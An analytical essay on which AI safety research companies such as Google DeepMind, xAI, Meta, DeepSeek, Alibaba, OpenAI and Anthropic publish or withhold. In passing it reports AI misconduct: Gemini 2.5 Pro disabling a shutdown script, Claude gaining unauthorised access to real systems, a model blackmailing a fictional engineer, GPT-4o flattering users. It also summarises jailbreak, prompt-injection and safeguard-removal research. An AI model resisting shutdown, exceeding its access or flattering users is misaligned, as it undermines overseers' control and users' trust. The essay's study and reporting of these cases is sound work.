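In one of their own cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This conclusion suits Google, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat. The team has also published less flattering results from Gemini 3 Pro's training records, where it found some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

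Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that researchers who choose projects by their expected impact are less likely to make important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team partly agrees, and its members differ over how much research driven purely by curiosity to do. Another reader thought the new approach particularly suited a large laboratory, which has the resources to work on a series of impressive tasks.

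The team also says that it didn't change direction to prove itself useful to Google, and that it has "a lot of autonomy" to pursue what it thinks best. Employees could hardly say otherwise in public, but other evidence supports the claim. The team's new goals concern future AI more than current products, and people outside AI companies had already made many of the same arguments. In December 2025, the team released a second Gemma Scope, for the newer Gemma 3 models, although it had lost much of its enthusiasm for the method.

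### Does the cloud explain the privacy research?

When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead of citations, privacy and security research stood out at Google DeepMind. If they are right that Google's interest in selling a secure cloud explains this, Google behaves partly like Microsoft or Amazon.

They offer this explanation in a footnote but don't test it. Their chart gives no numbers for small categories, so a subject could show up for Google, which has far more papers, but not for Anthropic, even if both gave it the same share of their research. Some of the work may also come from parts of Google outside the laboratory.

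Selling cloud computing may well be one reason Google does privacy research, but a company that depends on advertising and holds so much personal data would have good reason to do it anyway. In 2016, when Google researchers published influential work on training models without exposing individual people's data, including a method that leaves the data on people's phones, the company already had hundreds of millions of phone users to reassure.

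A study could separate the two explanations by comparing companies that hold a lot of personal data but have no large cloud business, such as Meta, with cloud companies that hold less. Strauss and colleagues have too few papers from Meta to make this comparison.

### What xAI publishes

xAI's safety publications are mostly policies and model cards. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it publishes model cards, safety evaluations and its risk framework. The Future of Life Institute doesn't count model cards, so xAI's zero doesn't mean that it has published nothing about safety.

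xAI was late to publish even model cards. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). A researcher at a rival company complained that xAI did nothing to assess safety and document the findings before release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous abilities, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports. xAI could have run such tests and decided not to publish them.

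xAI published its first model card that August, along with a *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that set some numerical limits. One limit was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit was also very generous, since Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%.

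xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published two months after SpaceX bought the company, is more substantial. It also shows how much xAI relies on other people's research:

| Test | Who developed it | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 43% | 27% |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint from the user | Anthropic | 7% | 4% |
| Cooperates with misuse when its instructions encourage it | xAI, building on Anthropic's Petri | 16% | 32% |
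| Talks another model into saying a codeword | OpenAI | 13% | 8% |

xAI also trains Grok to refuse requests with a method similar to OpenAI's deliberative alignment. A company can clearly benefit from its rivals' safety research without publishing any of its own. But Anthropic may not mind if this helps to make Petri a standard.

xAI discloses some unwelcome results, including the doubling in the third row. It explains that Grok had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. But the card doesn't name the outside testers or describe what they found, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

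Regulation probably explains some of what xAI publishes. Its December 2025 framework says it complies with a new California law on advanced AI, and the June 2026 version uses terms from the European Union's code of practice. The newer version covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, but has no numerical limits on risk. In 2025, xAI said it intended to publish its benchmark results and whether it was following its framework. In the 2026 version, xAI promises only to document the results of its risk assessments.

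The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and content moderation failures. Because that assessment reviewed the product, it provides little evidence about xAI's research.

Reports from inside xAI are also discouraging, though harder to verify. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) cites a former employee who said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged". In the same week, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced that they were leaving. In June, a former engineer sued, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Claims Journal, 2026). In September, SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with what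 *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) calls safety upgrades, but better safeguards in a product aren't published research.

### Does a rich parent make researchers free?

Being a conglomerate predicts almost nothing about how much Google DeepMind and xAI publish. In the Future of Life Institute's count, using either one's total to predict the other's gives an error of 40. Using the average of the other eight companies gives an error of about 29 for Google DeepMind and 16 for xAI. Predicting from the shared business model therefore makes the average error nearly 80% larger.

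This test is slightly unfair, because SpaceX bought xAI only in February 2026 and the count ends in May. Before that, xAI was a start-up that sold its own model and, from 2025, also had a social network. But if we classed it as a frontier-model firm, that class would have counts of 46, 28 and 0, and knowing that a company belonged to it would no longer improve the predictions. Google DeepMind is also much older and larger than xAI, which must explain part of the gap, though probably not why xAI had no qualifying publications in three years.

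The prediction about subjects is more accurate, at least for Google DeepMind. It publishes on alignment, interpretability, misuse and evaluation, and its parent company, Alphabet, still earns most of its money from advertising. xAI hasn't published a mix of research to compare.

Independence from model revenue seems to allow safety research but not to cause it. Google DeepMind's researchers were publishing on AI safety by 2016, years before the company had a chatbot to sell, and Google could afford to fund the work. But the research also depended on people who wanted to do it. Shane Legg had worried about the dangers of advanced AI since before he helped found DeepMind, and the company hired people who shared his concern. A worried founder isn't enough either, since Elon Musk has also warned about AI for years but xAI has published little safety research.

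A conglomerate's money gives its researchers time, and it can also fund researchers outside the company. Google DeepMind offers outside safety researchers between $5 million and $15 million a year, while the Future of Life Institute found no such programme at xAI. But the parent company can still limit what its researchers publish, and Google DeepMind now withholds some research for competitive reasons. Being free to publish also doesn't give researchers power over the company's decisions. In its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind committed to pausing development if a model reached a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready. By 2025, the company had dropped that commitment, while its safety researchers continued to publish.

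## What do companies that release open weights publish?

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have let anyone download their main models, as Meta did in its Llama years. The prediction was that such companies would release guard models, study tamper resistance (ways to stop people from removing a model's safeguards) and publish few reports of misuse. Meta and Alibaba have released guard models, but most of the work on tamper resistance seems to come from other organisations.

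### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the logs, ban accounts and quickly change the model. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what a developer loses by releasing weights. The developer can stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded keep working.

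Users can also remove the safeguards. They can turn off any filter that runs alongside the model, and they can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

In return, outsiders can study the model much more closely. They can read its internal activity, alter its weights and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which customers of a closed model mostly can't do.

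### How a guard model works

A developer can't filter how people use a model they've downloaded, but it can give them a filter to run alongside it. Meta did this in December 2023 with *Llama Guard*, a version of the smallest Llama 2 model fine-tuned to judge conversations (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Meta fine-tuned it using prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published.

The guard receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels the question safe but flags the answer as criminal planning. The company running the system decides what happens next, such as blocking the answer or showing a warning.

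That company can also rewrite the categories, because they are part of the guard's input. To train the guard to apply whatever list it receives, Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team found such cases by training a strict judge and a lenient one, then looking for disagreements between them. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Another version checks an answer token by token as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

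The usual measure of a guard's accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items it catches. On the English answers in WildGuardTest, a public test set, the medium-sized Qwen3Guard scored 79.5 out of 100 in strict mode, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 69.5. A score of about 80 could mean that the guard misses one in five harmful answers and that one in five of its alarms is false.

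Alibaba's headline average for the largest Qwen3Guard is 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, but this figure uses the better of the model's two modes on each set. A company using the model has to choose a mode before it knows what its users will ask. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard built on a Qwen model.

Scores also depend on how well a test's categories match the ones a guard learned. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 averaged 65.8 on a multilingual set of answers, while the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 averaged 53.4. Meta probably didn't make its guard that much worse, so at least some of the difference may come from the test.

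A guard model helps an honest company that worries about its users or its model's mistakes. It doesn't stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because that person won't run the guard. Guard models are therefore easier to explain as a service to business customers than as a response to the main danger of releasing weights.

### Meta's Llama years

Meta's other safety releases also left the protection to whoever ran the model.

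| Release | What it does | What is left to the company running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (from 2023) | Labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe | Choosing the categories and deciding what to do with flagged text |
| CyberSecEval (from 2023) | Tests a model for security faults and help with cyberattacks | Running the tests on its own version and fixing the faults |
| Prompt Guard and Code Shield (2024) | Detect attempts to hijack a model, and insecure code that it writes | Installing them around the model |
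| LlamaFirewall (2025) | Combines several checks for AI agents | Adding rules for its own agents |

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) tested seven models from Meta and OpenAI. On average, they suggested insecure code in 30% of the test cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added prompt injection attacks, which succeeded between 26% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

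The third version, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), came out with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It tested four risks to the companies and people using an application and four to everyone else. In one experiment, novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with help from the largest Llama 3 model. The help didn't significantly improve their success, although the experiment could have detected only a large effect. In another, researchers used the model to try to trick simulated victims into compromising their own security. Human graders found the model moderately persuasive, but slightly less so than GPT-4 Turbo.

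Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3's risks were comparable to those of other leading models, both open and closed. That is reassuring about its abilities, but Meta could not monitor or withdraw Llama 3 as OpenAI could GPT-4 Turbo. To protect against scams, they suggested that hosting services monitor use and run Llama Guard. A scammer with enough computing power could avoid both safeguards by running the model privately.

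Prompt Guard is a filter with 86 million weights, small enough to check every input with little compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how it looks for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the model's safety training, and for prompt injection. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines a newer version of Prompt Guard with Code Shield and an experimental auditor, which reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked the agent or that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

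Sahana Chennabasappa says in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that the system can work with any AI, open or closed, that lets developers add security measures. This looks like the research predicted for cloud-centric firms. Meta wasn't selling a cloud service, but it already used LlamaFirewall in its own products, so sharing the code took little extra work and outsiders could improve it.

Meta has also published threat reports on misuse, which mainly describe influence operations on Facebook and Instagram, where it can see what the accounts are doing. Meta does this research because it owns social networks rather than because it releases Llama.

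### Safety tests inside model reports

DeepSeek's most detailed public account of safety accompanies *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a 2025 *Nature* paper about making a model reason better. DeepSeek expanded its discussion of safety after comments from the journal's reviewers, so the discussion may reflect peer review as much as the company's own priorities.

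DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then used GPT-4o to judge the answers of several models:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

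The filter first checks each question against a list of keywords. It sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, which applies 11 written rules, and the service can then withdraw the answer. With the filter, R1 is about as safe as its American rivals in the test, but the filter runs only on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered model in the first row.

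DeepSeek published the full instructions for the second step and recommended that others who run R1 build something similar, but it did not release a guard model. It also acknowledged that users could remove R1's protections by fine-tuning, and that better reasoning makes the model's dangerous plans more practical.

Mistral's 2023 paper on Mistral 7B also reports a safety test in which a short instruction made the model refuse all 175 harmful prompts. In late 2024, Mistral began offering a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories. The service does much the same job as a guard model, but customers use it on Mistral's servers instead of downloading it.

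Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and its 2024 report on the GLM-4 models includes results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test developed by Tsinghua researchers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, including safety classifiers and jailbreak prevention. It also said that developers should be careful about training models to remove unwanted reasoning, because this could teach the models to deceive. OpenAI's experiments on monitoring reasoning models support that advice.

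Alibaba has published more research of its own. In 2023, Guohai Xu and colleagues released CValues, which tests Chinese models' safety and their judgement on social responsibility. In 2025, another Alibaba team described Oyster-I, a model trained to guide people who ask risky questions towards safe help instead of just refusing, since someone who mentions suicide, for example, may need to talk.

### Why the list shows so few

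The Future of Life Institute counted few papers from these companies (nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the others), partly because it focused on large-scale harm and excluded model cards and capability research. Those rules make it easy to leave out a safety test in the supplement to a paper on reasoning, even if the test is longer than some of the listed papers.

The list also has no entries for Meta or Alibaba in 2023, although they released Llama Guard, CValues and the first CyberSecEval that year. Llama Guard and CValues deal mostly with ordinary harmful content, so leaving them out is reasonable. It is harder to justify leaving out CyberSecEval, because the list is supposed to cover evaluations of dangerous abilities and CyberSecEval measures whether models will help with cyberattacks.

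Some Chinese work may be missing because it isn't in English. ETO's classifier read only English, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't mention a Chinese-language search in its description of the list. But Chinese AI researchers publish much of their work in English, including CValues and the Qwen3Guard report, so language probably explains only part of the gap. Some test results may also go to Chinese regulators and never become public.

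On these figures, the business model predicts the number of publications quite well. Estimating each company's count from the average of the other four in its class gives a typical error of about 4, compared with about 13 for the average of all eight other companies on the list. Nearly all of the improvement comes from Alibaba and the three companies with no publications, and the class average gives a worse estimate for Meta.

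The result also depends heavily on the definition of safety research. In ETO's much broader count, Alibaba and Meta each have more safety articles than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Who studies tamper resistance?

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, as of that October, with one family per developer. The ten included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but nothing by Meta or Mistral. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, a frontier-model firm, reported testing the effects of tampering with its model.

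A developer may have worked on tamper resistance without mentioning it, or described the work in a separate paper. Still, this evidence does little to support the prediction that open-weights firms would lead research on tamper resistance.

Universities, nonprofits and government researchers have done much more work than these companies on safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. In one method, researchers repeatedly attack a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, see how quickly its safeguards fail, and adjust the original so that the same attack works less well. The defence often fails against attacks that differ from those used in training.

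Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from groups including the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The trained model withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while most other defences last a few hundred steps at most when outsiders test them. But the filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave it a textbook containing the answers.

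Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack requiring thousands of steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although suitable training data may be harder to find. They also think private companies currently have limited incentives to do this research, since it is risky and no defence will withstand every attack.

An open-weights firm has another reason to hesitate over safeguards that resist harmful fine-tuning. Many customers download a model to modify it, and these safeguards could interfere with ordinary fine-tuning too. The prediction was based on the assumption that these companies would want an answer to critics who favour restricting open models, but they may find it easier to argue against the restrictions.

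The prediction does better on guard models, but only Meta and Alibaba clearly fit it. DeepSeek published instructions for a guard, and Mistral offers a hosted service. If those don't count as releasing guard models, most companies that release open weights may have released neither guard models nor tamper-resistance work, which was the condition for rejecting the prediction.

### Are open weights a contribution in themselves?

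Defenders of open release can argue that these companies contribute to safety mainly by releasing models, which a count of papers leaves out. The Future of Life Institute partly agrees, describing the weights released by Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral as "de facto deep access" for outside researchers. It also credits DeepSeek with releasing copies of models saved partway through training, which can help researchers identify when a behaviour first appears. Anthropic, by contrast, gives its deepest access to very few partners.

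Important studies have depended on open weights. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that made the models obey harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that, in each one, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the pattern prevented most refusals, which was useful both to researchers and to people who wanted an unrestricted model.

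DeepSeek-R1 was especially valuable because it showed its full reasoning when OpenAI was hiding its models' reasoning from customers. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that R1's reasoning could contain more harmful material than its final answers. The interpretability start-up Goodfire used R1's weights to study the model's internal activity. Frontier-model firms also benefit from open models. Anthropic, for example, released versions of its natural language autoencoders for several of them.

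The main objection is that this leaves safety research to others. A developer knows what data it used, has the computing power to run large experiments and can fix a fault before anyone downloads the model. Outsiders usually find faults after release, when nobody can recall the downloaded copies. They also have to pay for the research themselves or find someone who will. The Future of Life Institute found no grant or mentoring programme for outside safety researchers at any of the five companies.

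Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety testers from legal action, and that some impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder outside testing. They argue that companies should be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. Two of the five companies scored lower on Stanford CRFM's transparency index in 2025 than a year earlier, Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29, although the index had also become stricter.

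A developer can release weights and also publish safety research. Meta did both in its Llama years, and Google DeepMind released interpretability tools for its open Gemma models. Open weights do help safety research, but they would help just as much if the developer had no interest in safety. R1 would have been equally useful to Zhou and Goodfire if DeepSeek had never tested it for harmful answers, so their studies are very weak evidence of how much safety research DeepSeek does.

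## Which safety findings do companies keep to themselves?

Post-deployment research is the study of how a model behaves and affects people in real use. Only the company that runs a popular chatbot can see what happens when hundreds of millions of people use it. The company can find out how often users describe chest pains, what the model tells them, and how many users come back every night because they are lonely. A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity would publish little of this research.

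### How large is the gap?

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers in their sample for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion". After adjusting for joint authorship, they found 67 matches among the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 among the universities' 3,578 (6%). The percentages in the table are shares of all of each group's generative AI papers.

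| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
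| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All topics | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers match several topics. The paper's text also gives 57 university papers on medicine instead of 53.

Medicine and misinformation account for most of the difference between companies and universities. If the companies had written about medicine at the universities' rate, they would have about 23 papers on it instead of nine, and the same is true of misinformation. They would have seven papers on behaviour instead of six. Without medicine and misinformation, the companies' share is about 3.5% and the universities' about 3.2%. Some of the medical gap may exist because several of these universities have medical schools.

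A keyword search also misses papers. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses might not match. A study of loneliness among chatbot users might not match the behavioural terms. A paper on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, would match them even if it had nothing to do with users. Many matching papers aren't about harm. Strauss and colleagues classified only 26% of the medical papers and 38% of the behavioural ones as safety research.

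Six company papers on behaviour in more than five years is still very few, and Strauss and colleagues found none from either group on addiction to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

### Liability, privacy or different priorities?

Strauss and colleagues think companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down harms from their products. They point to lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In such a case, a company's own study of its teenage users could help the plaintiffs.

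Companies may also withhold findings because of privacy law. European law restricts what they can do with sensitive conversations, such as those about illness or sex. This is a good reason not to publish conversations, but a weaker one for withholding statistics about them. A company's concern for privacy is also hard to separate from its interest in protecting itself in court. When news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the court ordered it to hand them over. The objection may have been sincere, but if successful it would also have kept evidence from the publishers.

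Many safety researchers at these companies also care most about catastrophic risk, so the companies may not need to stop them from studying chatbot addiction. Strauss and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. But the lack of published research on addiction is also consistent with concern about liability. A study in which a model blackmails a fictional engineer is embarrassing, but it doesn't identify anyone who could sue.

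The strongest reason to doubt that liability explains the whole gap is that academics rarely study these subjects either, even though nobody can sue a university over what ChatGPT tells a patient. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack the data. If so, companies and universities could have similar gaps for different reasons.

### What have companies published since?

The search ended in March 2025, and companies have since published several studies of the kind it found missing. That month, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may also lead people to use it more. In June, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

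OpenAI has also been fairly open about its models' flattery. After it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, it admitted that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published the figure even though the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued it two months earlier and disclosure could have increased its legal risk. The figure accompanied an update that OpenAI said had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, so a company may be more willing to disclose a problem once it has a fix to announce.

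In Anthropic's most relevant study, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which is awkward for any company that uses customer satisfaction to improve its product.

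These studies narrow the gap in public evidence on emotional reliance and flattery more than on medicine and finance. They come from the two frontier-model firms, which have the logs to do this work and, according to the liability theory, face the greatest legal risk from publishing it. Outsiders still can't check the figures against the conversations.

### Slower publication at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us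 putting out the transformer papers for general use now", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017.

An embargo on strategic papers is ordinary commercial secrecy, and it does the public fairly little harm if the papers do come out six months later. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* makes the more serious allegation that DeepMind held back work showing that its models performed worse than others. If that happens often, the published papers will make Google's models look better than they are.

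A former employee told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said that researchers first give the affected company a chance to fix them. Google DeepMind said that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

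Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, but the company was also moving people from research to products. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a later Financial Times analysis, from July 2026, that found most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, on predicting protein shapes, had changed jobs within the company in the previous year. The fall in publications may therefore reflect less research as well as more secrecy.

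Companies can also publish safety results too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", then published a short card about three weeks after the release. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google said it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI, which isn't a conglomerate, had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card.

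### The disputes at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, such as evidence that AI might replace workers. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In a parting message, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

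OpenAI replied that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that it had expanded the team. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but should also build solutions because it puts the technology into the world. That aim is reasonable, but it could become a reason to delay any finding the company has no solution for.

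Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for very capable AI, complained that the company's limits on publishing had become too restrictive. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's policies. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its members (Fortune, 2024). The evidence is mostly about what employees felt able to publish, and people who leave over a disagreement aren't a random sample. It doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed a particular safety finding.

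### The allegations against Meta

The allegations against Meta are more specific and better documented, but they concern virtual reality and social media rather than its Llama models. In September 2025, six current and former researchers alleged that after Congress began to scrutinise the company in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers wanted "plausible deniability" (AFP, *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, 2025). Sattizahn (2025), one of the six, told senators that the group had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

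Some of the alleged limits applied before any research began. A senators' letter from Senator Blackburn's office describes instructions at Meta not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. If that is right, even someone who read all of Meta's unpublished studies would miss the problem, because Meta never collected the answers.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said that a few examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Meta also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022, and that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. Savage told senators in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025)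 that Meta's account was untruthful.

Outside research can sometimes help settle disputes over whether an unpublished study was sound. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. But in 2018, economists including Hunt Allcott paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in wellbeing. This makes the result of Meta's study more believable, though it doesn't show that the study was sound.

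### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's redactions are the easiest to examine because the company let an outside organisation, METR, read much of what it withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing this evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted evidence.

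This gap was much larger than in earlier reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists only five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. OpenAI had also redacted parts of METR's report on GPT-5, including some long extracts from the model's reasoning, but Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

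Anthropic's public and private accounts sometimes differed in emphasis. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement left out how close the estimate was to two, though it wasn't false, since Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

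Anthropic left some evidence about misalignment out of the public version of its risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the omitted examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also removed all details of an incident that Claude, in its own review of the report, had judged especially informative about alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific description, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

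Anthropic publishes some bad news in detail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company had disclosed three in July. It found the fourth, which it might otherwise have missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

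### Commercial secret or safety precaution?

Anthropic may have made its redactions for commercial reasons, protective reasons, or both. A training method that speeds up research is valuable to competitors, and a company that sincerely believes AI is advancing dangerously fast would also have a safety reason not to share it.

Anthropic's redactions look more like an effort to protect technical secrets than to hide embarrassing findings. The company could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but it removed nothing. It removed far more from the assessment that drew on its training data. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report and had fewer secrets to reveal.

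When a company withholds details of a security flaw, the timing can help show its motive. If it is protecting people, it should be willing to publish the details once it has fixed the flaw, or at least explain why they are still dangerous. Security is a less convincing explanation if the company still withholds them after the fix, or if it withholds the general finding and not just the attack instructions. A set six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's doesn't depend on whether a flaw has been fixed.

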